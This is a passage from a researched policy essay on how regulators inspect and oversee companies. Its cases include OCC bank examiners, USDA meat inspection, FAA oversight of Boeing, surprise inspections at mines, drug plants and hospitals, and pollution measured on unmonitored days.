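One explanation is that the examiners were focused on other parts of the bank. The OCC considered the portfolio low-risk hedging. Its capital markets examiner had ten staff, who spent most of their time on the investment bank because it held more assets than the Chief Investment Office. The OCC also had derivatives specialists in its London office but assigned none of them to examine the traders there. Its internal review later found that it had failed to investigate the breaches, so this criticism does not rest only on the senators' hindsight.

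The examiners had found an important weakness well before the losses. In December 2010 they told the Chief Investment Office to document its investment policies and decisions, and made this a Matter Requiring Attention. According to the OCC, the office's head, Ina Drew, objected for 45 minutes and complained that the regulator was trying to destroy the bank's business. Drew remembered a good two-way discussion. In her written reply, she promised better documentation for one group of portfolios but did not mention the other, which contained the credit derivatives. The OCC did not notice the omission. It should have checked the bank's progress by December 2011 but put this off until the autumn of 2012, by which time the losses had already occurred.

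Examiners had recognised and reported the fault, but no action followed. Proper documentation would have required the office to explain the portfolio's purpose, and might have shown how far it had moved away from hedging.

Deference explains only part of this. The senior OCC examiner at the bank said that pushback was very common and that executives had once yelled at examiners and called them "stupid". In early 2012 a junior examiner went to discuss some findings with one risk manager and found the heads of risk from every line of business waiting for him. The OCC still issued its letter largely as he had presented it, so the examiners at the bank could stand up to it, at least sometimes. The clearest deference came from higher up in the OCC. After JPMorgan announced a $2 billion loss in May, the head of the OCC's large bank division advised the new Comptroller, Thomas Curry, that the loss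 was an embarrassment and not a safety issue, and Curry asked whether it was not "a little more than an embarrassment issue".

Even after the press reports, the OCC was slow to learn how bad the losses were. On 10 April the bank sent a table of positions that omitted profits and losses, which the lead capital markets examiner considered "pretty much useless". By the end of the month the OCC regarded the matter as closed. On 4 May the bank reported current losses of about $1.6 billion, although its internal records showed a total of $2.3 billion for the year.

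Examiners did better on the question of whether traders had overvalued their positions to hide losses. They knew that the bank's trading partners disputed its prices, by as much as $690 million, and on 9 May they asked the chief risk officer about it. He denied that the values were wrong. In July the bank restated its first-quarter results to add $660 million of losses. It told the subcommittee that it had believed the values were honest until June, when it began reviewing its staff's phone calls, which British rules required it to record. The trading partners' prices and the recorded calls both came from outside the bank's reporting system, and both proved more reliable than the information that came from it.

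How much an earlier inquiry would have saved is uncertain. By the end of March the portfolio had lost about $1.4 billion, including the $660 million. That total was less than a quarter of the final loss, but the bank already held the positions by then and could not exit them cheaply. In January the traders had estimated that cutting risk-weighted assets by just $10 billion would cost $516 million. The best time to intervene was probably 2011, when the portfolio was much smaller and the OCC had already received reports of its breaches.

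### What examinations change

One bank's losses cannot show what examiners usually achieve, since nobody knows what JPMorgan would have done without them. Some economists have found better comparisons. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, after a regional regulator moved its headquarters from Little Rock to Dallas in the 1980s. Most of the regulator's supervision department refused to move. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* reports that 37 of the 48 employees left, and most of those who stayed were junior administrators. Two field agents had to cover almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles, about twice the area of Texas.

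The regulations stayed the same, and thrifts in other districts kept their supervisors, so they are a useful control group. Kandrac and Schlusche found that the thrifts with few supervisors lent more riskily, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital. More of them failed, and their failures cost more, partly because the depleted regulator took longer to close insolvent thrifts. In a 2017 version of the paper, Kandrac and Schlusche reported that the extra risk-taking stopped when Washington sent 250 staff from other districts to the region for six weeks in 1986. Oil prices collapsed that year and might have discouraged lending in the Southwest anyway, but that would not explain why the thrifts had taken more risk before.

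This is strong evidence that supervision restrains banks, but it is little evidence about the effect of stationing examiners inside them. Even at full strength, a department of 48 could not have kept someone at each of almost 500 thrifts. The region lost ordinary supervision, with visits and somebody to call when a thrift got into trouble.

*The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2020) studies unexpected inspections of Italian banks. Supervisors chose the banks almost at random, so the inspected banks should have resembled the others beforehand. After an inspection, banks were more likely to reclassify loans as non-performing, which means admitting that the borrower is not paying as agreed. Passalacqua and colleagues infer that banks tend to under-report losses and keep lending to weak firms unless somebody checks. Lending fell for a while after the inspections,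 but the wider economy benefited.

Portuguese inspectors went through several banks' loan books in 2012 and 2013, after the country's bailout. In *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending*, Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues studied the effect on "zombie" firms, which are no longer viable but survive because banks keep refinancing them. A bank has a reason to do this if a default would force it to record a loss. Once inspectors had made a bank recognise its losses, it had little to gain by hiding them, and it became 20% less likely to refinance a zombie firm. A bank that would have refinanced 50 out of 100 such firms, for example, would now refinance 40. The firms that lost their credit soon defaulted.

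In an earlier version of the paper, Degryse, Bonfim and colleagues found that banks changed their lending only in the sectors that inspectors had examined. The inspections evidently did not make banks more honest in general. Sixty examinations a year are therefore less reassuring to an overseer if a bank can keep its worst practices in areas they do not cover, as the Chief Investment Office did.

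The Italian and Portuguese inspectors made a difference by checking what the banks reported about their loans. Visiting teams can do this well. A resident team may know better where to look and can return the next week, but none of these studies compares resident and visiting teams.

### Whether to move examiners out

In 2013 a team of supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore and a former International Monetary Fund staff member reviewed the OCC's work. Their review, published by the OCC (2013), recommended moving examination teams from individual banks to shared OCC offices and giving a larger role to lead experts, who would compare the same risk across several banks.

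The London Whale episode supports the second idea. According to the OCC, JPMorgan was the only major American bank that used its excess deposits for short-term trading in credit derivatives. Someone comparing banks might have noticed this quickly, but the residents at JPMorgan examined only that bank. The team responsible for its Chief Investment Office also had no derivatives specialists until about April 2012. The case for a shared office is less clear, because the examiners' main failure was leaving email unread or unanswered, which they could have done in any office.

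The OCC accepted part of the advice. In its *Summary of Responses to Peer Review Recommendations* (2014), it promised to rotate large-bank examiners to another large bank every five years in cities that had more than one. It argued, much as the NRC had, that this would bring fresh perspectives. Examiners in these cities can also change banks without moving house, which avoids the main drawback of rotation for nuclear inspectors. Examiners in cities with only one large bank would presumably stay at the same bank.

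The agency also planned to have fewer examiners on site without changing the total number assigned to each bank. American Banker's *OCC Plans to Rotate Resident Examiners at Large Banks* reported that about 130 of the 580 examiners in large-bank supervision (about 22%) already worked in shared OCC space. A later plan would reassign top experts to industry-wide reviews, according to Compliance Week's *OCC Pushes Forward With New Approach to Bank Supervision*.

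Curry wanted to leave only a few examiners inside each bank and move the rest to regional teams. Bloomberg News reported that the OCC began to reconsider this in President Trump's first term, under Keith Noreika, a former bank lawyer. The New York Fed had begun a similar effort years earlier to move most of its roughly 200 in-house examiners back to its own offices. Only a few had moved, though it still intended to relocate the others. The slow progress may reflect doubts about the idea or just the difficulty of moving people. It also means that regulators missed a chance to move examiners out of some banks, leave them in others, and compare what each group found.

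In May 2026 the Federal Reserve and the OCC paused some cybersecurity examinations of the largest banks, according to unnamed sources cited in *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026). Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic, could quickly find weaknesses in software, and the regulators wanted to give banks time to fix theirs. The sources said that examiners were still in touch with the banks about cybersecurity and that a delay did not mean less oversight.

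That is plausible for a few months, since the people who would answer examiners' questions are often the ones who have to repair the systems. But at JPMorgan, an examination ended with a letter that could oblige the bank to fix a problem, and the OCC was supposed to check afterwards that it had. An examiner who only keeps in touch may hear about a weakness just as early, but this creates no such obligation, so a long pause in examinations would leave more to the banks' own judgment.

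## Meat plants and aircraft factories: watching the work or watching the company's own checks

Bank examiners work largely from reports that a bank writes about itself, but the Federal Meat Inspection Act requires Department of Agriculture (USDA) inspectors to examine the carcasses of all livestock slaughtered for food. A parallel law covers "the carcass of each bird processed". In the 1990s the USDA tried to hand much of this work to the companies' own employees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already relied on company employees to check aircraft, with permission from Congress. Both agencies have had to decide whether their inspectors should examine the product or check that the company has examined it.

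### Carcass-by-carcass inspection

Inspectors from the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the USDA agency that inspects meat, traditionally stood at fixed points along the slaughter line. They used sight, touch and smell to examine the head, organs and exterior of each carcass for tumours, inflammation and parasites. They passed the carcass if they found nothing wrong and held it for a veterinarian if they suspected a problem.

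By the mid-1990s FSIS saw two weaknesses in this system. Inspectors cannot see, feel or smell salmonella or *E. coli*, which the agency considered serious health risks. Plants also had little reason to remove bad carcasses when a government inspector would do it for them. FSIS therefore designed a pilot in which plant employees would sort the carcasses. Federal inspectors would watch the employees and examine a random sample of the carcasses the employees had passed. Three volunteer plants began testing the new system in September 1999.

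A group of federal inspectors, their union and the Community Nutrition Institute sued. The government argued that an inspector who watches a plant employee examine a carcass has inspected it, and a district court ruled in its favour. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Glickman* (2000). Judge Randolph wrote that inspectors under the pilot would be "inspecting people not carcasses", and that one might as well call umpires pitchers because they watch others throw baseballs. He reasoned that people can observe something without paying close attention, but the meat laws require a critical appraisal and leave government inspectors to decide whether meat is fit to eat.

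The judges ruled on what Congress had required, not on what makes meat safer. They did not weigh the agency's argument about bacteria, and inspectors cannot see salmonella even when they look at every carcass.

FSIS revised the pilot so that plant employees still sorted the carcasses but a federal inspector then examined each one. By early 2002 the pilot covered 19 chicken plants, three hog plants and two turkey plants, according to FSIS. The D.C. Circuit upheld the new version in *American Fed'n of Gov't Employees v. Veneman* (2002) because federal inspectors personally examined every carcass leaving the line. The inspectors' union, AFGE, pointed out the court's warning that it might judge a permanent rule differently.

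The USDA has since written similar systems into permanent rules. Poultry plants have been able to adopt them since 2014 and hog plants since 2019. A chicken plant under the 2014 rule can run at 140 birds a minute with one federal inspector at the end of the line, who has about 0.43 seconds for each bird. Under an older system, an inspector saw at most about 35 birds a minute, or one every 1.7 seconds. The USDA has also given some plants waivers to run at 175 birds a minute, or about 0.34 seconds per bird. The 2019 hog rule removed a limit of 1,106 animals an hour, but a federal court in Minnesota struck down that change in 2021 because the department had not considered the danger to workers. In March 2025 the USDA extended waivers for faster lines and said it would write higher speeds into its rules.

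A federal employee who spends a third of a second on each bird meets the requirement to look at every carcass, but it is hard to call that look a critical appraisal. As the line speeds up, the result depends more on the plant's own sorters, as it did in the pilot that the court rejected.

### The Boar's Head outbreak

Inspectors must examine each carcass at slaughter, but in plants that turn meat into ham and sausages, they mostly check whether the company keeps the place clean and follows its own safety plan. In 2024, liverwurst from a Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia, caused an outbreak of *Listeria monocytogenes*, a bacterium that can grow in refrigerated food. According to FSIS's *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025), 61 people in 19 states fell ill, 60 were hospitalized and 10 died.

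The plant's regular inspectors worked for Virginia's agriculture department. The Talmadge-Aiken Act of 1962 allows states to inspect federally approved plants on the USDA's behalf. State inspectors receive the same training as federal ones, apply the same rules and enter their findings in the same database.

These inspectors recorded 69 violations in the year to 2 August 2024, according to Meat+Poultry. During the outbreak, FSIS (2024) reviewed the plant's file and counted 35 violations between 19 January and 18 July, or about one every five days. Inspectors had repeatedly found meat residue on equipment before the day's production began. They had also found black mould, dripping condensation, flies in vats and blood on the floor of a raw-meat cooler.

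FSIS took no administrative enforcement action against the plant in those six months. This may be partly because of how it measured violations. The inspectors had carried out 1,048 tasks, so the 35 violations came to only 3.3%. To identify risky plants, the agency used a narrower rate that covered only rules it linked to public health. From April to June, Jarratt's rate was 1.47%, well below the early-warning threshold of 2.49%. Such a rate doesn't show whether a plant keeps failing the same check, because ten repeats of one violation can count the same as ten unrelated violations.

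FSIS also tested a product sample from Jarratt in the laboratory every month, the highest frequency in its routine programme, and did not find the problem. If 1% of packages had been contaminated, for example, 12 random tests would have had only an 11% chance of detecting it.

Federal specialists from FSIS had also assessed the plant in person in September and October 2022. Bill Marler, a lawyer suing over the outbreak, reproduces their findings in *Has FSIS been "asleep at the switch" since 2022?* The specialists found green mould, holes in the walls and thick rust above uncovered products. On three days they found dirty equipment after the company had finished its own pre-production check. On one of those days, inspectors tagged an area as unfit for use at 5:41 a.m. and removed the tag about an hour later. The specialists wrote that major deficiencies could pose an "imminent threat to product"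 and recommended citing the plant, but they ended their assessment with "No follow up visit is necessary."

The inspectors at Jarratt had recognised and reported many individual faults. The plant had to clean up each time, but nobody with the power to suspend production treated the violations as a single problem. FSIS concluded in its review that inspectors need better training and tools to recognise such patterns. That is probably true, but the specialists in 2022 had described insanitary conditions throughout the plant, and the agency could have sent them back.

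State health officials, not the plant's inspectors, found the contaminated liverwurst. Maryland confirmed the bacterium in an unopened package on 25 July 2024, and FSIS suspended the liverwurst line that day. Its specialists had meanwhile taken 81 samples inside the plant. Only one tested positive, a sample from a pallet jack that workers moved between the raw and ready-to-eat areas. FSIS stopped the remaining lines on 29 July.

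The plant's quality manager told the specialists that employees had to change aprons, gloves and arm covers when they moved to a line making a different product, according to FSIS's *Revision of the Notice of Suspension* (2024). The plant had no written rule on this, and the specialists also saw employees move between such lines without changing, which the company's account would not have shown them. By then it was too late for much of the meat, and the company recovered about 2.6 million of the more than 7 million pounds it recalled, according to Fortune (2025).

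### What the USDA changed

Inspectors now check every ready-to-eat plant weekly for specific *Listeria* risks, such as leaks, cracked floors and construction work. FSIS also promised that supervisors will follow up in person when an assessment finds systemic problems, which would have applied to Jarratt in 2022. Its laboratories have begun testing for other *Listeria* species because these grow in the same conditions, and finding them can reveal a cleaning problem before the dangerous species appears.

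*USDA to expand testing at deli counters* (Beach, 2026) describes another change, which FSIS will phase in from January to March 2027. Whenever inspectors take a product sample in a plant, they will also swab two surfaces that touch food and two that do not. Specialists used to take most such swabs, at irregular intervals. At Jarratt, one of the 20 swabs from surfaces that did not touch food was positive. If that rate were typical of a contaminated plant, two swabs of such surfaces a month would have about a 71% chance of finding the bacterium within a year. This estimate rests on only one positive swab, and FSIS has not published the results of its pilot in three districts, but regular swabbing looks more promising than product tests alone.

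The USDA also replaced the state inspectors at Jarratt with its own and promised to monitor the plant more closely for 90 days after it reopened, according to Food Safety Magazine. Production resumed on 2 February 2026. Federal inspectors may get their superiors' attention more easily, but the state inspectors had already reported the violations, and federal officials saw no need for a return visit.

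A better test of the reforms is what happens when inspectors report the same fault again. At another Boar's Head plant, in Petersburg, Virginia, inspectors recorded dozens of violations between July and December 2025, according to The Independent's *Boar's Head plant reopens after listeria outbreak that killed 10 people*. In October one inspector found ham moulds smeared with residue and noted the fifth occurrence of a violation in a month. The company's chief food safety officer, Natalie Dyenson, said that specific problems with liverwurst production had caused the outbreak and that dried residue had already gone through a step that kills germs. If she is right, counting dirty moulds is a poor way to predict illness. But FSIS named poor sanitation as a notable contributing factor at Jarratt, and residue can shelter bacteria that arrive later.

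FSIS has fewer people to follow up such reports, having lost about 9% of its staff in the first half of 2025 (Investigate Midwest, *After USDA cuts, complaints over food safety spike*, 2026). Complaints about meat, poultry and egg products rose by nearly 40% that year, though publicity about the outbreak may have made people more willing to complain. It is unclear whether anyone will face a penalty for Jarratt. In *I asked USDA where the Boar's Head criminal investigation stands*, Marler (2026) says he asked FSIS about any referral to the Justice Department and received 78 pages that did not answer his question.

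### How the FAA delegates

An airliner has hundreds of thousands of parts, and workers cover many of them with panels long before the plane is finished. The FAA does not have the staff to check them all. Aviation law expressly allows it to authorise private persons to examine, test and certify on its behalf, so the reasoning in *Glickman*, which rested on the wording of the meat laws, does not apply to aircraft.

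A new plane needs three kinds of approval. A type certificate covers the design, and a production certificate covers the factory and its quality system. Each finished plane also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Under the Organization Designation Authorization programme, selected Boeing employees do much of the checking for the FAA while Boeing pays their salaries.

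The arrangement gives the FAA access to people who know the aircraft far better than most outsiders could. It also relies on them to delay their own employer's product when something is wrong. Two crashes of the 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people and drew attention to how much of the design approval the FAA had left to Boeing. In 2019 the agency stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 after finding production defects.

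### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an emergency exit that the airline did not need. Four bolts should have stopped the plug from sliding out of place. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found that the bolts were already missing when the plane left Boeing's factory about two months earlier.

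Workers had opened the plug in September 2023 so that a supplier's employees could replace damaged rivets beside it. Boeing's procedures required a removal record, which would have prompted an inspection after the workers closed the plug. Nobody made the record, so nobody inspected the bolts. An auditor could have read every removal record in the factory and found nothing wrong. A reviewer who compared different kinds of record might have noticed that one was missing, because Boeing had a record of the rivet repair, which required opening the plug. The clearest evidence was a photograph Boeing employees had shared by text message. It showed the plug closed without bolts in the visible positions.

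The FAA itself was issuing the MAX's airworthiness certificates at the time, so delegation does not explain why the plane was certified. The agency's inspectors came at the end, when an interior panel hid the place where the bolts should have been. To see directly that the bolts were missing, an inspector needed to be beside that plane at the right moment in September.

The FAA had a better chance of noticing that Boeing's workers often failed to follow the removal procedure. In its 2025 final report, the NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to adequately train, guide and supervise its workers. It also found that ineffective FAA surveillance and audit planning had contributed to the accident, because the FAA had not made Boeing fix repeated failures in the same process. FSIS had made much the same mistake at Jarratt, where it had the individual violations on file but did not act on the pattern.

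In June 2024 Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told a Senate committee that the agency had been too hands-off, focusing too much on paperwork audits and too little on inspections. By then the FAA had capped MAX production at 38 planes a month and sent more inspectors into the factories of Boeing and its fuselage supplier, Spirit AeroSystems. In a six-week audit, Boeing failed 33 of 89 product checks, the New York Times reported. At Spirit, inspectors saw mechanics use a hotel key card to check a door seal, a practice the paperwork probably didn't record.

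Adding inspectors solves only part of the problem. In October 2024 the Transportation Department's Inspector General concluded that the FAA's processes for identifying and resolving Boeing's production problems were ineffective, and made 16 recommendations. An inspector on the factory floor can report a missing bolt, but the agency still has to find out whether other planes have the same fault and why Boeing's own checks missed it.

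### Boeing regains some of its powers

From 29 September 2025 the FAA again allowed Boeing to issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 planes. The company and the agency would issue them in alternate weeks. In October the FAA also let Boeing raise MAX production to 42 planes a month.

Two weeks before it announced the return of certification powers, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague who worked on the FAA's behalf to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could deliver it on schedule, even though the colleague had determined that the plane did not meet the standards. The allegation describes the pressure that makes delegation risky, though it does not show how Boeing behaved in 2025.

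The FAA said it had reviewed Boeing's production quality, but its announcement gave no figures. It also argued that the change would give its inspectors more time to watch planes being built. The door plug supports that argument, because the bolts were visible during production but hidden by the time anyone issued a certificate. The alternating weeks could provide better evidence than the FAA has published so far. If FAA inspectors re-examined random samples of the planes Boeing had certified and the planes they had certified themselves, they could see whether Boeing's employees let more faults through.

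## Surprise inspections in mines, drug plants and hospitals

When FAA inspectors reached the Alaska Airlines plane, an interior panel already hid the missing bolts, though nobody had installed it to deceive them. A company that wants to deceive inspectors needs to know when they are coming, which is why many agencies try to keep their visits secret. How much surprise helps depends largely on what the company could change with advance warning.

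### Warnings at Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, run by a subsidiary of Massey Energy, killed 29 miners and injured two. According to *Fatal Underground Mine Explosion*, the investigation report by Page, Watkins and colleagues for the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the disaster began when methane caught fire. The company was running a cutting machine with worn bits and missing water sprays, which could ignite the gas. A small methane explosion then set off coal dust that the company had let build up through the mine. Spreading enough rock dust, a powder that keeps coal dust from burning, would have prevented the larger explosion. In *Upper Big Branch*, an independent panel reporting to the state's governor also called the explosion "a failure of basic coal mine safety practices" (McAteer, Beall and colleagues,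 2011).

Because the mine safety law bans advance notice, inspectors arrived at Upper Big Branch unannounced, but they still had to travel from the entrance to the crews underground. Security guards radioed the mine office when inspectors arrived, according to Power Magazine. Dispatchers then alerted the crews. The dispatchers testified that they would have faced consequences if they had not. MSHA found that the warnings gave crews time to fix or hide hazards. The company also changed the ventilation in areas where inspectors planned to go, so they did not see the airflow that miners normally worked in.

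The company's records were misleading too. It had to list every hazard its examiners found in an official examination book, which inspectors used to guide their visits. It also kept production and maintenance books for internal use. Keeping several books is legal, as Safety and Health Magazine's *MSHA* explains, but hazards have to appear in the official one. MSHA's coal administrator, Kevin Stricklin, cited three dates on which the internal book recorded safety problems and the official book did not. Some of these entries matched conditions at the time of the explosion, including the removal of water sprays from the cutting machine. An inspector who trusted the official book could therefore inspect the wrong part of the mine.

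Miners could have corrected this picture through MSHA's anonymous hotline, but the agency received no complaints about conditions underground for about four years before the explosion. Miners testified that managers had threatened their jobs. When one foreman stopped production to fix the ventilation, a witness heard the subsidiary's president threaten to get rid of the whole crew.

In October 2011 a federal court convicted Hughie Elbert Stover, the mine's former head of security, of a felony for making false statements to MSHA about advance notice of inspections. He had told investigators that Massey prohibited guards from giving such notice, but the evidence showed that he had personally told the guards to give it.

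Surprise inspections would not have solved every problem at the mine. Federal inspectors had already recorded many violations there despite the warnings, and some of the conditions behind the explosion were too large to hide in a few minutes. The company had installed one row of extra roof supports in a tunnel where its plan required two, and part of the roof there fell and restricted the airflow. Coal dust had built up over weeks and months, some of it since miners first opened that part of the mine. Even the official book listed conveyor belts that needed cleaning or rock dust and did not get it.

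An inspector who walked through those tunnels could have seen much of this even if the mine had been warned. In KUNC's *Mine Disaster Probe Finds Intimidation, False Papers* (2011), Clay Mullins, a miner whose brother died in the explosion, blamed MSHA and the state as well as Massey. He argued that the accident would not have happened if the regulators had enforced the law. MSHA (2012) reviewed its own enforcement during the 18 months before the explosion and emphasised how the company had concealed its violations. Concealment is a good explanation for why inspectors saw misleading ventilation, but a poor explanation for why coal dust remained for months.

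### Foreign drug plants

Massey had to break the law to learn when inspectors were coming, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which inspects plants that make medicines for the American market, told foreign drug companies in advance. GAO found in 2019 that the FDA almost always arrived unannounced at plants in the United States but gave foreign plants up to 12 weeks' notice. The law did not require this notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA announces expanded use of unannounced inspections at foreign manufacturing facilities*. The FDA probably gave it because investigators from the United States may need visas and because an overseas trip wastes money if the plant is shut for maintenance.

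With 12 weeks' notice of an inspection, a plant can clean a room, retrain the people who work there and rewrite the records of what they did before. The cleaning and training help patients for as long as they last, so advance notice can do some good, but the rewritten records only mislead the FDA.

FDA staff based in China and India had made some unannounced visits, but they carried out only 27% of the agency's inspections in China and 10% in India. According to CIDRAP's *New report highlights weak FDA oversight of foreign firms making medications*, investigators also relied on translators provided by the plants, and told GAO that this raised doubts about the accuracy of what they learned. An investigator who arrives unannounced but questions workers through the company's translator loses some of the advantage of surprise.

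The FDA planned two pilot programmes to deal with these problems, one using unannounced visits and the other independent interpreters. In 2022 GAO recommended that the agency follow leading practices in designing them. If the FDA made surprise visits mainly to plants it already distrusted, investigators would find more violations on those visits even if advance notice made no difference. For a fair comparison, the FDA would need to choose at random which plants receive notice.

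The unannounced pilot covered India and China. In January 2025 the FDA was still evaluating the pilot's interim results, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged*, so it was not yet clear whether surprise visits found more than announced ones. Advance notice may not be the main problem. In June 2024 the leaders of a House committee complained of "tremendous variation in inspection outcomes" among the FDA's foreign drug inspections. If some of that variation comes from the investigators rather than the plants, a surprise visit by a lenient investigator may achieve less than an announced visit by a strict one. An investigator's earlier visits to the same plant could also affect the outcome.

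On 6 May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign plants that make food, essential medicines and other medical products, so that foreign companies would receive the same scrutiny as American ones. This aim is reasonable even without results from the pilot, because the FDA has long considered unannounced inspections normal in the United States. Sidley's *U.S. FDA Plans to Increase the Number of Surprise Foreign Inspections* (2025) notes that the change could affect companies in any country, not just India and China.

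But the policy needs investigators. The FDA carried out 621 foreign and 444 domestic drug inspections in fiscal year 2023, 36% fewer than in 2019, according to GAO's *FDA Should Implement Strategies to Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024). The FDA attributed the drop partly to a shortage of investigators. Pink Sheet's *GAO Chides FDA For Prioritizing Foreign Inspections Based On Pre-approval Concerns* mentions that a Senate spending bill for fiscal year 2026 included $10 million for unannounced foreign inspections. The announcement alone may lead some managers to improve their plants, since they can no longer count on a letter 12 weeks ahead. But they will presumably relax again if few investigators come.

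### Records instead of a visit

The FDA can also request a plant's records instead of visiting. It used such alternatives more after the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted its inspections in 2020, and had largely resumed visits by March 2022. Records allowed some oversight when investigators could not travel, but it is less clear how well this worked, and GAO recommended that the FDA evaluate its remote methods.

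Unlike a surprise visit, a records request lets a plant know what the FDA wants to see and gives it time to prepare the file. At Upper Big Branch, for example, an agency that asked the company for its official examination book would have received a real document with the worst entries missing. Records are more useful for comparing many plants and choosing which to visit. They are also useful when an outsider can check them against something the plant does not control, such as a customer's own laboratory tests.

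### Hospital patients during inspection weeks

American hospitals provide better evidence of how much an inspection improves work while the inspectors are present, which neither the mine nor the drug plants can show. The Joint Commission, which accredits the hospitals, sends inspectors without warning every 18 to 36 months. They stay about a week and watch how staff wash their hands, manage medicines and write up notes, among many other things. A hospital that performs badly can lose its accreditation or even close.

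Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, compared patients admitted during inspection weeks with patients admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after. They used records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, covering 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. There were 244,787 admissions in inspection weeks and 1,462,339 in the other weeks. The two groups were similar in age, sex and reasons for admission, as one would expect if hospitals could not choose the inspection date.

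Of the patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the others. After adjusting for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.22. If inspections caused the whole gap, they prevented about 290 deaths among the patients admitted in those weeks, with an interval from about 25 to 540. At major teaching hospitals, the death rate was 5.93% in inspection weeks and 6.41% in other weeks, and the adjusted gap was 0.38 points.

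The lower end of the main estimate's confidence interval is close to zero, so as a separate check, Barnett and colleagues assigned random inspection dates 1,000 times and recalculated the change in deaths each time. The real change was larger than 99.5% of the random ones. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

It is also unclear what the hospitals did differently. Infections with *Clostridium difficile*, which better hygiene might have reduced, did not change significantly, and neither did the study's other measures of patient safety. According to Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, Barnett and colleagues suspect that staff simply paid more attention. Hospitals might also have postponed leave or put more senior doctors on the wards. Vineet Arora, a doctor not involved in the study, asked in The Rheumatologist whether safer practices or something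 else explained the result.

The improvement disappeared soon after the inspectors left, which suggests that a week of inspection does not change a hospital's habits. The pattern also means that inspectors see better care than patients usually get. Barnett told reporters that an inspection measures a hospital's capacity to "mobilize the troops", according to Fox News' *When hospital inspectors are in town, fewer patients die, study says*.

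Every inspection in the study was unannounced, so the study cannot show how much surprise added. It measures the observer effect while inspectors are in the building and everyone knows they are there. Their arrival is not a complete surprise either, because hospitals know when they have entered the "survey window" in which a visit is due, as the Society of Hospital Medicine's *The Joint Commission* describes, and many train their staff to be ready. If this preparation had already improved care in the weeks before a visit, the true effect of the inspection would be larger than the measured one.

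### Air pollution on unwatched days

A study of air pollution comes closer to isolating the effect of predictability, because the inspection dates were public in advance. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses monitors across the country to judge whether counties meet its limits on fine particles. Many of these monitors run only one day in six to save money, because a technician has to fetch the filter that collects the particles. The EPA used to publish the calendar online before each year began.

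In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to measure particle pollution around monitoring sites that sample the air one day in six. Across 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013, pollution was 1.6% higher on days when the monitor was off. The monitoring day shifts through the week, so lighter weekend traffic cannot explain the gap.

Several comparisons suggest that people were responding to the monitors:

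| Where or when Zou looked | Gap between unwatched and watched days |
|---|---|
| All sites with a one-in-six monitor | 1.6% |
| After a month above the annual limit | Over 7% |
| When recent air was well below the limit | None detected |
| Sites that monitored every day | None detected |
| Sites after the monitor had closed for good | The gap disappeared |

The gap was therefore largest when a county had the most to lose, since a county that breaks the limits faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal money for roads. When monitors closed, pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored and changed little on the others. This implies that monitoring led polluters to cut emissions on the one day in six they were watched, without emitting more later to make up for it.

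Zou cannot identify who was responsible at any particular site, because the satellite passes only once a day, at about 10:30 a.m., and measures a whole column of air over an area ten kilometres square. But he found signs that local governments played a part. They were about 10% more likely to issue public warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy, on days when the monitors were running. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood product manufacturers. These plants usually run well below capacity, so they can move work to another day more easily than a coal power station can.

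The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found a similar problem in later data. It estimated that from 2014 to 2020 pollution was about 9% higher when one-in-three monitors were off. Its result for one-in-six monitors was inconclusive, whereas Zou had found a clear gap at one-in-six sites and no statistically significant gap at one-in-three sites.

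The methods may explain part of this disagreement. The inspector general used pollution estimates that combine satellite data with readings from the monitors, so the estimates could change when a monitor is off even if the air does not. Zou deliberately used less-processed satellite data. The inspector general also found a 4% gap at daily monitors, which should never be off. Local agencies could be scheduling maintenance for dirty days, but smoke or heat could also disable a monitor. The inspector general found no proof of misconduct at any specific site. The EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses.

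Auditors are unlikely to settle such questions from the records. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's air agency, the EPA selected about 20 data points for detailed review. The inspector general estimated that the agency submits about 446,000 data points for fine particles alone over the three years an audit covers.

In December 2024 the EPA agreed to stop publishing the calendar. This may have limited effect, because state and local agencies still receive the dates, and Zou's evidence suggests that some local governments were helping to lower pollution on monitoring days. Anyone else who learns one date can work out the rest by counting every sixth day. A random schedule would be harder to predict but would complicate the technicians' rounds. Monitors that run every day avoid the problem but cost more. They have become much more common, and the share of fine-particle sites that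 run only on some days fell from 58% in 2014 to 20% in 2023.

### When unpredictability helps

The evidence from hospitals and air monitors suggests that people take more care when they believe someone may be watching. If they know exactly when they will be watched, they may stop taking extra care once the watching ends. Unpredictable visits can spread the extra care over many more days, but only if the possible penalty is large enough.

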